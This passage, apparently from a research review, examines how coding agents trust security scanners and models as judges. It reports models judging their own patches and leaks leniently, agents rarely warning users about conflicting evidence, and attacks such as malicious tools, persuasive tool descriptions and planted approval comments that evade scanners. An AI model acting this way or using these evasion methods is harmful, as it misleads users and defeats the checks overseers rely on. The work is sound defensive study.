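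A smaller search test included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Their adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and their override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model answered only 90 questions, once with the tool and once without, so these figures have wide margins of error. They still make it unlikely that only small models have the problem.

Agents often noticed that something was wrong. Most made more tool calls when the results were false, especially with the code executor. Two Qwen models provide their full reasoning. In the arithmetic runs where they gave the false answer, they had mentioned a conflict 87.9% and 96.0% of the time and stated the correct value 73.0% and 64.2% of the time. The evidence on reasoning is weaker for the GPT and Gemini models, which provide only summaries. Two GPT models mentioned a conflict in 4% to 15% of the available summaries.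 Agents rarely warned the user. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content included a warning, or 1.5% when Muse-Glimmer-30B is excluded.

None of these three tools was a security scanner, so applying the results to scanners is an inference. The search test gives little guidance on false alarms because the researchers had removed the right answer from the results the agent received, whereas an agent facing a false alarm usually still has the task description and its own code. The arithmetic test is closer because the agent could check the number itself, but the test's instructions told agents to use the tool. When the researchers put the same false numbers in the user's message, without a tool, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8% for the six models compared. This change in presentation made little difference with the sub-agent and slightly increased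 adoption of false search results. An agent's trust in a scan may therefore depend on the instructions and the format as well as on the model.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that reliable tool results helped agents, but persistently misleading ones could leave the same agent worse off than having no evidence about the task. The BaxBench results fit this pattern, because one mistaken rule raised the same false alarm on task after task.

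### Whether stronger models defer more

The research seems contradictory on whether stronger models are better at spotting mistaken alerts, as they should be. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) tested agents on sorting research papers into 40 subject categories. Each agent could call a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by the links between them, in this case citations. Larger models deferred to the network more.

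The agent built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the tool 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on how similar a paper's neighbours were. Average agreement rose with model size, from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. The tool also offered an anomaly score, described to the agent as a sign that the network was probably wrong. In 83% of cases, the largest model requested only the predicted category, without requesting the score.

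Deferring to this tool was often sensible. The 7-billion-parameter agent was right about 48% of the time with the tool and 26% without it. Two models from other families, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time and were less accurate than the tool. For papers whose neighbours mostly shared their category, Wang and Vemuri found that an agent that looked up the neighbours' categories was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the graph tool. But the agent with the graph tool couldn't have chosen this method, because they gave the lookup to a separate agent.

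In tests by Yang and colleagues, larger models usually adopted fewer false results. In arithmetic, Qwen3-30B adopted 52.2% of them, while Qwen3-235B adopted 37.9%. A version of the larger model that reasons at length before answering adopted 19.2%. Exceptions included GPT-OSS-120B, which did slightly worse than GPT-OSS-20B in arithmetic.

The two studies are compatible for several reasons. Wang and Vemuri tested much smaller models, and almost all of the increase in deference came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At that scale, a rise in agreement may mostly reflect a new ability to use a tool properly. They also measured agreement with an honest tool that was usually better than the agent, whereas Yang and colleagues measured acceptance of answers that were always false. Larger models knew more of the answers in Yang's tests but had little independent basis for judging the graph tool.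 The near-total deference may also be partly specific to the Qwen family.

Together, the results suggest that a larger model resists a scanner's mistakes better when it has another way to judge the answer. A builder can't assume that a stronger model will correct those mistakes, particularly when the agent can't access the facts that would reveal them.

Wang and Vemuri also tried to predict when to distrust the tool. A rule that switched to the neighbour lookup when the neighbours' categories were consistent raised accuracy from 71% to 83% on the papers where the lookup worked best. It lowered accuracy on the rest, and overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 47.5% compared with 48.1%. They estimated that the best rule using the information available could recover only a sixth to a third of the possible gain.

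### Several detectors that disagree

The study closest to security work is *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, October 2026), in which models investigated records of network traffic using reports from four detectors. The model saw each detector's verdict and stated confidence, then labelled the traffic as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. It could instead abstain and pass the case to a person.

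Zhang replaced the reports of one, two or three detectors with the same false verdict, so that attacks were reported as harmless and harmless traffic as an attack. Five of the six equally sized categories in the test set were attacks, so five sixths of the false verdicts reported an attack as harmless. The ranges below cover two versions of the test, one with the same faulty detectors throughout and one in which the faulty detectors varied.

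| False detectors, of 4 | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: gave the false verdict | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: gave the false verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | n/a | 97% | n/a |
| 1 | 64–72% | 2% | 50–54% | 0% |
| 2 | 29–34% | 17–19% | 16–21% | 7–10% |
| 3 | 7–8% | 49–52% | 0% | 39–40% |

With one or two false detectors, the models mostly abstained instead of accepting the false verdict. Raising the false detector's stated confidence made the models abstain more often but hardly increased how often they accepted the verdict. When Zhang raised the stated confidence from 50% to 99%, Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate rose from 1% to 13%. The larger 14-billion-parameter version abstained more at every confidence level.

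The same problem occurred when unaltered detectors disagreed. On 300 such records, Llama-3.1-8B abstained 63% of the time and was right in only 37% of cases. A vote weighted by each detector's past accuracy was right at least 99% of the time. The models' explanations suggest that they were mainly counting detectors. When they abstained on false evidence, they cited disagreement between the tools in 94% of their explanations, even when three of the four tools agreed.

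In the BaxBench result, by contrast, a model received an alert from a single scanner and usually obeyed it. Adding a second scanner could therefore make agents stop needlessly instead of complying too readily, although the two studies used different models and tasks. A fixed rule for combining the scanners' reports may work better than asking the agent to settle their disagreements.

The accuracy figures probably don't carry over directly to current agents. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, the traffic came from a 2017 laboratory dataset, and Zhang generated the false verdicts artificially. The models also could not examine the traffic themselves, whereas a coding agent can read the line a scanner flags.

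### Instructions to verify

Yang and colleagues tested three short instructions on six models. The Compare instruction was to compare the tool's result with the agent's own knowledge and with the task. The Verify instruction was to make one substantively different check if the result conflicted with either. The Disclose instruction was to report conflicting evidence to the user and explain which claim the agent had used.

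The table shows the adoption rate when the results were false (lower is better), followed by accuracy when they were correct (higher is better).

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

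Verify had the best balance because it reduced adoption with all three tools with almost no loss of accuracy. Compare reduced adoption more with search and the sub-agent, but it also made some agents doubt correct results. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results, for example, fell from 90.7% to 71.5%.

The effects varied a lot between models. In arithmetic, Verify cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but left Gemma-4-31B's at about 20%. With the sub-agent, Qwen3-30B's adoption rate rose from 42.2% to 49.1%. A builder should therefore test the wording on the model that will use it.

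For a scanner, an instruction like Verify could require the agent to run one relevant test before acting on an alert that conflicts with the task. In the BaxBench case, the agent could apply the suggested change and then try to connect from outside the container. This would give the agent a specific action to take, whereas the original prompt only specified which instruction took priority. Nobody has tested whether such an instruction would reduce overcompliance.

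### Reliability labels and independent checks

A tool can also label how reliable its results are. Yang and colleagues added such labels to false search results and told the agents to consider the labels. Average adoption of the false results was 75.4% without a label, 70.3% with a "low" label and 74.9% with a "high" one. The low label reduced adoption for all six models. Numerical scores had less effect, and none of the labels had a significant average effect unless the prompt told the agent to consider them.

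A scanner could similarly label each rule with how often its alerts have been correct. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that developers of static analysers publish the false-alarm rate of each rule and let users switch off noisy ones. Agents still adopted 70% of the false content marked as unreliable in search results, which suggests that switching off a bad rule will do more than labelling it.

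These labels should come from measurements, because a faulty detector can report high confidence in a wrong verdict. Zhang recommends not trusting a tool's stated confidence and keeping a source of evidence that the tool can't alter. In his system, the software first takes a vote in which each detector counts equally, whatever its confidence. It then compares the raw traffic with known examples of each category. If the detectors disagree too much or the comparison contradicts their vote, the language model receives all the evidence and decides.

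With three false detectors, this raised accuracy from at most 8% to between 84% and 88%. A fixed rule using the same comparison was always right with up to two false detectors, and right 80% to 83% of the time with three. The language model therefore helped only when most of the detectors were wrong. The test favoured the system because the comparison by itself was correct in every condition.

The independent check can make mistakes too. When Zhang gave 5% to 30% of the known examples the wrong category, the check's accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%. The system then repeated many of the check's errors, even when all four detectors were right. Counting the check as a fifth vote worked better when at most one detector was wrong, and worse when two or three were.

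The wording of the evidence also matters. An earlier version of the system gave the model numerical scores. In 307 cases, the model chose the false verdict even though the comparison favoured the correct one, and 88% of its explanations misreported the comparison as supporting the false verdict. Zhang then changed the report to state plainly which category the comparison supported, and accuracy rose to between 94% and 100%. He treats this as a hypothesis because he revised the wording after seeing failures on the test set. Plain wording is easy to try in a scanner's report.

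### Filtering alerts before the agent sees them

Telling models to ignore alerts about behaviour that the task or deployment requires didn't work, so Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out those alerts before agents see them and overcomply. They didn't test a filter, but their counts give a rough idea of the benefit. The table shows the outcomes under Steering with and without the network rule.

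| Model | All rules | Without the network rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 64 solved, 32 broke | 64 solved, 14 broke |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 solved, 51 broke | 15 solved, 38 broke |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1 solved, 24 broke | 1 solved, 17 broke |

Removing this one rule would have cut the recorded breakages by more than half for DeepSeek without losing any repairs. It wouldn't have been enough for either Qwen model, which mainly struggled to carry out the repairs. These figures are approximate because several rules can interrupt the same program, and the counts leave out some of the damage.

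A person can switch off such a rule once for a whole project. Other false alarms depend on the surrounding code, so the filter must examine each alert. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested two ways of doing this on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms.

In one method, a language model decided which warnings to discard. In the other, called EVIDENT, the model only reconstructed the context of the code, and a program analysis then determined whether the reported error could occur. EVIDENT removed 78 to 102 of the false alarms, depending on the model, and kept every real bug, which would raise precision from 20% to between 33% and 41%. With GPT-5.5, letting the model decide gave slightly higher accuracy, but it discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs.

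This is a strong reason not to let a model silently discard security alerts, because the agent gets a false all-clear for each bug the model discards. But EVIDENT's kind of analysis wouldn't have solved the BaxBench problem. The server did accept outside connections, as Semgrep reported, and only the task specification showed that this was intended.

### Requiring the agent to fix or justify

Lunghi and colleagues propose requiring the agent to respond to every alert by either fixing the flagged code or justifying it with the part of the specification that requires it. In the BaxBench case, the agent could cite the line that requires the server to listen on 0.0.0.0 and leave the setting in place. The researchers haven't tested this rule.

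*CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a similar system for repairing existing projects. The agent explores the code and classifies each warning as true or false. It then fixes the code or suppresses the warning, and checks the change by building the project, scanning it again and running its tests. In one false alarm, a variable appeared to be unused because the code that used it was generated by a library. The system outperformed earlier methods on 1,000 warnings from 106 projects. This suggests that agents can handle warnings selectively, but it doesn't show that they can recognise when a security alert conflicts with a task.

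An agent might also write a convincing justification for leaving a real flaw in place. The software could reduce this risk by checking that the quoted requirement appears in the specification, and by refusing justifications for rules that flag the most dangerous flaws. Asking for an explanation may not be enough by itself. The closest tested instruction, Disclose, had the smallest effect of the three on search and arithmetic and barely changed adoption with the sub-agent. A trial of fix-or-justify should therefore count both the working programs it saves and the real flaws that agents justify.

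## When a model judges its own work

Many scanners are language models, and often the model that judges an output is the one that produced it. A coding agent may review its own patch (a proposed change to existing code) before submitting it, or rate the risk of a command before running it. The model may miss a flaw in its work because it doesn't know that it is a flaw, which may also be why it made the mistake in the first place. It may also be able to recognise the flaw but judge it too leniently because the work appears to be its own. Reviewing the work in a new conversation can reduce this leniency, but it can't help the model recognise flaws it doesn't know about.

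### Mistakes that author and checker share

A model that doesn't treat Python's standard XML parser as unsafe will use the parser and then approve the result. A second model helps only if it catches problems the first one misses, and models seem to miss many of the same problems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match), while those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

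Studies disagree on whether choosing a model from another developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Both may be right, because the first result comes from multiple-choice questions and the second from judging which of two responses is better. None of these studies measured security flaws, but they still give a builder reason to treat agreement between two models as weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests.

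### One action in two places

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, judge their own work leniently. In one coding experiment, models wrote patches for bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software projects, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests determined whether each patch was correct.

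In a second coding test, the researchers planted comments that appeared to come from a project's maintainer and encouraged unsafe code, such as database queries vulnerable to injection. They kept only the patches that followed these comments. Models then rated each patch's security risk from 0 to 10 or decided whether to approve it.

Two further tests involved computer use. One had 200 prepared situations, half of them phishing or scam emails. In the other, an agent handled a company's email and could leak confidential documents.

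The researchers varied where the action appeared in the transcript. In the baseline format, it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response. In the previous-turn format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

The table shows how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch got a better rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5 wrote all the patches.

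| Format | GPT-5 rates its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.99 | Not stated |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 ranked about 1% of pairs wrongly when it rated patches in a new conversation, and 11% when it rated a patch in the same response that produced it. Ratings rose most for failing patches, which are the ones a checker needs to catch.

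The effect was larger in some safety tests. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction. In the email test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Opposite reversals also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

When the patch stayed in a user's message, telling a model that it or another model had written the patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. Letting the model reason more before rating didn't consistently reduce the bias.

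### Why tests on other authors' work mislead

In the test of code correctness, ratings became unreliable when a model had written the patch itself and judged it in the same conversation. The bias depended on both conditions. GPT-5 judged its own patches well when they appeared in a user's message, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches well even when they appeared as Claude's own earlier reply.

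Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action serves as a commitment that influences the later judgement, and that training models to behave as coherent agents may contribute, but they didn't establish the mechanism. The patch also reflects what the model considered correct a moment earlier, so defending it probably fits the transcript better than condemning it. This is less likely to be true of someone else's patch.

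Developers often test a checker on saved outputs from other models or people. Here, this test would have produced a score of 0.99 for a format that scored 0.89 or 0.92 on the model's own work, and a developer might have used the higher score to choose an approval threshold. The scores in the table come from two different raters, which could explain part of the gap. However, the researchers also compared many pairs of models, and the largest shifts occurred when a model rated its own work.

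In one exception to the pattern, models also underestimated risk in the 200 prepared computer-use situations, although they hadn't produced those actions. The study used simple prompts and short interactions, so the size of the bias in a long session with many tool calls is unknown.

### How many dangerous actions pass

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches that follow planted instructions, and the software blocks any patch with a risk rating of 5 or more out of 10.

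1. The model rates the patches in a new conversation. The ratings average 6.9 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about 10 patches fall below 5 and pass.
2. The model rates the same patches as its own earlier replies. If approvals rise fivefold, as in the setting above, 50 patches pass.
3. With the same spread of ratings, the average has to fall by only 1.9 points, from 6.9 to 5.0, to let through that many.

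The starting ratings are hypothetical, and only the fivefold increase comes from the study. A small shift has a large effect because many ratings lie just above the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed patches, but it would also block more harmless ones. No threshold above 0 would stop a leak that the model rates 0.

The earlier net-benefit example also assumed that the scanner missed 10% of threats. If it missed 50%, the net benefit at a loss of 1,000 per threat would fall from +4.1 to −0.7. A lenient judge would probably raise fewer false alarms too, but even with no false alarms, the net benefit would be only +0.5.

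### Contrary results

Other research tests self-preference, a model's tendency to choose its own answer over a competitor's. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue that earlier studies greatly overstated it. A judge that couldn't answer a question is also likely to be unsure which answer is better, so it may pick its own wrong answer by chance. To measure this effect, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked the judge to choose again. Across 9 datasets and 16 models, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and 44% of the experiments showed either no bias or a bias against the judge's own answer.

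This criticism doesn't explain Khullar and colleagues' result, because they compared ratings of the same action by the same model. But it weakens the general claim that models favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found large differences between judges. GPT-5 wrongly credited its own outputs 1.54 times as often as those of other models, while the ratio for Claude Haiku was 0.90.

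Evidence on authorship labels is also mixed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story elements chosen from a fixed list, so writing style could not reveal the author. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With labels, models rated their own selections an average of 4.92 out of 7 when the selections were marked as their own and 4.50 when they were marked as another model's. The gap was almost the same for other models' selections.

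By contrast, *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the names on cybersecurity plans and found an average shift of 0.0 when a judge saw its own name. Chae and colleagues' effect of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is near the top of the range that Khullar and colleagues considered small. Labels may therefore affect subjective judgements modestly and technical ones little, but neither label study repeated the test of moving an action within the transcript.

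### Ways to make the judge more independent

The simplest remedy is to copy the proposed action into the user's message in a new conversation. For GPT-5's patches, this raised the figure from 0.89 or 0.92 to 0.99.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found a smaller benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Song scored each review with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for one review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in that session. The fresh session's advantage was statistically significant only over the second review. Song claimed more in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew those claims after finding that the results were inconsistent between runs and that one run's records couldn't be verified.

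The two studies are compatible. Song inserted the errors after the model had written the material, so the model was judging mistakes it hadn't made. Khullar and colleagues found the bias weakest in such cases. Song also cites Tsui, who found that 14 open models failed to correct their own errors 64.5% of the time on average, although they could correct identical errors presented as someone else's.

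An answer can still carry signs of its author after the name is removed. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models choose between their own answer and a competitor's on reading questions. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise that answer, and less likely to prefer it when the answer was wrong. Restyling code without changing its function had a similar effect on two Llama models.

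They then had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers were in its own style. Self-preference rose again, because the judge now chose the answer it agreed with. Disguising an answer's style can therefore reduce favouritism based on style, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge shares with the answer. Self-preference may also have been a smaller problem than it first seemed. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated a version of this test, two of the three models showed no excess preference for their own wrong answers.

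**A different model.** In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and Flash-Lite revised each rejected answer once.

| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | n/a | n/a |
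| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (same model) | 58% | 85% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 4% | 0% |

The model was too harsh when it checked its own answers here. It caught the most errors, but its rejections were weak evidence that an answer was wrong. A rejection multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.5, compared with about 29 for gpt-oss-20b. Its mistaken rejections did little damage only because the solver usually ignored them. Of the 18 correct answers it rejected, the solver changed 3, all to wrong ones.

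Only gpt-oss-20b produced a statistically significant gain over no review, and its advantage over self-review could be due to chance. About 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which lowered both of its rejection rates. The Llama model could solve almost none of the problems and changed no final answers, so a reviewer that is a different model also has to be competent at the task.

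A rule-based scanner, such as a static analyser, applies the same rules whoever wrote the code, so authorship can't bias its results. It also doesn't share the model's gaps in knowledge, although it has its own, as the low recall on SecEvalPlus showed.

### A second pass that tries to disprove findings

In an Anthropic product that searches existing code for vulnerabilities, Claude re-examines each of its findings and tries to prove or disprove it, according to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026). The product then rates the severity of each finding and Claude's confidence in it, and a developer must approve any fix. *Claude Security*, Anthropic's page for the later version of the product, describes the same re-examination. Help Net Security's *Claude Code scans, verifies, and patches code vulnerabilities* reports that this re-examination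 reduces false positives, but the article provides no independent test.

Anthropic's guide *Using LLMs to secure source code* recommends running the verifier in a fresh container without the first agent's files or conversation. The verifier receives the code and either the written finding or a working attack, and is prompted to assume that the finding is false. Anthropic warns that the verifier may simply agree with the first agent if it reads that agent's reasoning.

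According to Anthropic, adding such a verifier roughly halved the rate of findings that nobody could exploit. Requiring the verifier to build a working attack brought the false-positive rate close to zero. These are the company's own claims about teams it worked with, and Anthropic doesn't say how many findings the claims cover or how many real flaws the verifier discarded.

A second pass that tries to disprove findings can raise precision but not recall, because it examines only what the first pass flagged. When an agent checks its own patch, the main danger is that it approves something unsafe. A fresh judge could instead try to attack the patch, as FALCON does and as the guide recommends for repairs.

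An independent checker still needs to know the project. One team in the guide had a 40% false-positive rate even though the attacks worked, because the developers didn't consider the bugs security problems in their system.

### When self-review is useful

The model that did the work has context that a fresh judge lacks, such as an instruction that explains why a flagged setting is needed. In Song's experiment, a single review in the original session found 18% of the errors in how the work fitted its intended setting, while a review in a fresh session found 13%. Song didn't test that difference. Access to the instructions probably doesn't fully explain it, because a fresh reviewer given the original prompt found only 9%.

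Self-review can also improve code. In Lunghi and colleagues' tests on RiskyPy, it nearly matched scanner-guided repair for one of the three models. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation also takes little extra computation, because the software can reuse the model's earlier processing of the transcript.

Anthropic combines the two approaches in its development work. Claude suggests security improvements in the session where it writes the code, and a compulsory review follows at the testing stage. This limits the harm from leniency, because the author's opinion of its own code doesn't decide whether the code goes ahead. The reviewer can still have the context it needs if the software starts a new conversation and includes the user's request, the relevant specification and the proposed change.

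## How attackers exploit scanners that agents trust

Most of the errors described so far happened without anyone trying to fool the scanner. But an attacker can study a scanner and look for threats it misses. This can be worth the effort because one false all-clear may let through an action that the agent or a reviewer would otherwise have questioned.

In the earlier net-benefit example, scanning was worth +4.1 per output at a loss of 1,000 per threat. If every threat came from an attacker who could evade the scanner, recall would be zero and the net benefit would fall to about −6.7. Most of that loss comes from threats that get through because other checks are less strict after a clean scan. If reviewers would have caught only 13.6% of threats without the scanner, the net benefit would be about −3.1.

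Many scanners are free to download, so attackers can also test one version of a threat after another in private until one passes. If a scanner missed a random 10% of versions, an attacker would have a 90% chance of finding a miss within 22 attempts. Real misses aren't random, so the true number could be much higher or lower. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had commercial language models write malicious tools for agents at an average cost of 1.3 to 3.3 cents per working tool, depending on the model. At those prices, 22 attempts would cost less than a dollar.

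### Threats that pass the scan

The 1,300 standalone tools in MalTool covered 13 malicious behaviours, such as stealing credentials, deleting files and encrypting a disk. An automatic test confirmed that each tool did what the researchers intended and rejected tools too similar to earlier ones. The researchers also hid malicious code from this set in 5,727 real tools from public directories.

They then ran six scanners on both sets. The table shows the share of malicious tools each scanner missed, averaged over the 13 behaviours and calculated from the published figures.

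| Scanner | Missed, standalone tools | Missed, code hidden in real tools |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal (general malware detection) | 100% | 99.7% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 85% | 63% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% |
| Tencent A.I.G. | 59% | 63% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% |

Miss rates varied widely by type of attack. Cisco's scanner missed 1% of the standalone tools that abused credentials but all of those that hijacked the computer's processor. All six scanners together missed 76% of the standalone tools that encrypted files.

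The better results on hidden code are probably misleading. Semgrep missed nearly all the malicious code when that code was scanned by itself, so many of its additional alerts are presumably about other lines in the real tools, and it would raise them on the harmless originals too. Hu and colleagues found that the scanners had high false-alarm and miss rates, so running all six would probably interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

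Some attacks leave little for a scanner to find in any single item. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that sell agent subscriptions and pay for the model calls themselves. The attacker is a customer who supplies a tool that truthfully reports whether some background work has finished, and a prompt that asks the agent to confirm completion before it stops. The agent keeps checking while other activity keeps the work unfinished. In one test, a task that normally took 5 tool calls reached the limit of 200.

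Five industrial scanners, including products from Cisco and Lasso Security and a review by a language model, flagged none of the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues had crafted. Four research detectors each flagged between 0 and 6. The researchers ran this test themselves, and their method favours tools that pass a model's review, so these tools are unusually hard to detect. A clean scan was also partly correct, because the harm requires the matching prompt and continuing updates. In a test limited to 40 model turns, the agent never called the crafted tool under the original prompt. It called the tool once when the background work had finished and 36 times when it hadn't.

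In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the attack in a tool's name and description. The description leads the agent to choose the tool and pass it private information, such as the user's prompt or the conversation so far. It presents this information as necessary for accurate work and contains no obviously malicious order.

The researchers who designed the attack also tested four detectors on 200 malicious and 200 harmless tool descriptions. MCPScan, which Ant Group built for this kind of tool, missed all the malicious ones, and three general detectors of prompt injection missed 97% to 100%. The detectors flagged at most 2% of the harmless descriptions, but that low false-alarm rate is of little use when they miss nearly all the malicious ones. The researchers used only MCPScan's check of descriptions because the tools' code was a harmless placeholder. A real attack would also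 need code that sends the information away.

Three OpenAI models chose the malicious tools in 56% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the information sought. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them in 22 of 100 cases when it had 20 tools to choose from.

Both attacks show the limits of scanning an item once and in isolation. The surrounding software can defend against OverServe by limiting how many calls or how much money a task may use, although a low limit would also stop long legitimate tasks. It can defend against ContextLeak by checking what the agent is about to send to a tool, but Jia and colleagues note that this reduces usefulness because many tools need some private information to work.

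### Material written to influence a scanner

A guardrail model receives its instructions and the material it scans in the same input. An attacker could, for example, write a code comment saying that the security team has already approved the next line. A rule-based analyser ignores the comment unless a rule refers to it, but a model may treat it as evidence or even as an instruction.

ContextLeak provides indirect evidence of how well attackers can persuade a scanner to approve a malicious tool, because an agent choosing a tool also judges text that an attacker may have written. With Qwen-3-8B as the agent's model, a simple handwritten attack got the malicious tool selected in 11% to 15% of cases. JudgeDeceiver, a method designed to manipulate models that act as judges, reached 51% to 65%, and ContextLeak's readable descriptions reached 86% to 92%. Selecting a tool is a different task from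 scanning one, so these rates shouldn't be read as evasion rates for scanners.

DataSentinel, one of the detectors in that study, includes a defence against text that takes control of the model. It gives the model a secret key along with the material and checks whether the response contains the key. If an instruction in the material diverts the model, the response omits the key. DataSentinel missed every ContextLeak description, probably because persuasive text can change a model's judgement without stopping it from following its original instructions.

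Developers can also train a model to separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. Jia and colleagues tested three such methods on agents built from Llama-3-8B. The original model chose the malicious tool in 34% to 67% of cases. Training with StruQ or SecAlign reduced this to between 6% and 10%, while Meta-SecAlign had almost no effect.

StruQ and SecAlign also lowered the quality of the information the model passed to harmless tools, from 3.55 out of 10 to 2.83 with StruQ and 2.57 with SecAlign. Jia and colleagues attribute much of the apparent protection to this general loss of ability. The original model chose the right tool only 18% of the time even without an attack, so the test is a poor measure of how much the training would weaken a capable agent.

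Another defence is to keep the attacker's wording away from the language model that judges the tool. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system in which software turns evidence about a tool into a list of facts, such as whether the tool starts other programs or contacts the network. The model then judges those facts against written rules. Ravindran and Deochake didn't test attempts to manipulate the model. Some of the facts also come from the tool's own description, so an attacker could still try to manipulate the step that extracts them.

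### Reports that carry an attacker's text

A useful alert often quotes the line it concerns. If an attacker planted that line in a downloaded package or a web page, the quotation puts the attacker's words into the agent's transcript as part of a trusted tool's output. A scanner may therefore repeat a planted instruction to the agent even when the scanner has not been compromised and its alert is correct.

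Two earlier attacks that Yu and colleagues used for comparison show how text that an agent reads during a task can change its behaviour. A2M, which they adapted to put misleading text in a tool's replies, increased tool calls by 17% to 50%. LoopTrap, which distorts the agent's judgement of whether it has finished, increased them to between 2 and 10 times the normal number. Yu and colleagues' code review caught all the tools they had built for these attacks, but reviewing a legitimate scanner's code wouldn't reveal text that enters its reports from a scanned file.

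How text reaches an agent also affects what the agent does with it. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, packages of instructions, code and other files that users install to extend an agent. They found 104 vulnerabilities that let a malicious skill make an agent do something harmful. When they pasted the same instructions into the user's message, only 33 of the 104 attacks worked.

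Chance may explain some of that drop, because the researchers repeated only attacks that had succeeded as skills, and an agent's behaviour varies between runs. The records showed that agents had taken different actions or used different inputs, but had not explicitly refused. Some of the agents' software includes instructions to read and follow an installed skill, and a prompt with instructions to act on scan results may give a scanner's report similar authority.

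A scanner can avoid most of this danger by reporting in a fixed format. The report might contain only a rule number, a line number, a severity rating and an explanation that the scanner's developer wrote in advance. It should leave out comments, quoted code and file names, since an attacker can choose these. The agent can still open the file if it needs more detail, but it then reads the text as part of the file, not as the scanner's finding.

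The disadvantage is losing explanations that fit the case, which helped agents in Mou and colleagues' tests of TS-Guard. A prewritten explanation for each rule might preserve some of the benefit. Lunghi and colleagues prepared recommended fixes this way, but nobody has compared reports with prewritten explanations and reports with case-specific ones under attack.

If a report must quote the material, the software can label the source of each part and state that quoted text isn't an instruction. The model can ignore these labels, and the earlier tests of reliability labels suggest that they may have little effect. For stronger protection, the software can enforce the distinction, for example by requiring a separate check before any action that relies on quoted text. To do this, it must record where the text came from. Wang and colleagues found that agent frameworks that considered a skill's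 origin used it to grant permissions, not to restrict them. OpenClaw, for example, has a setting that runs programs bundled with an installed skill without asking the user.

### When the scanner is malicious

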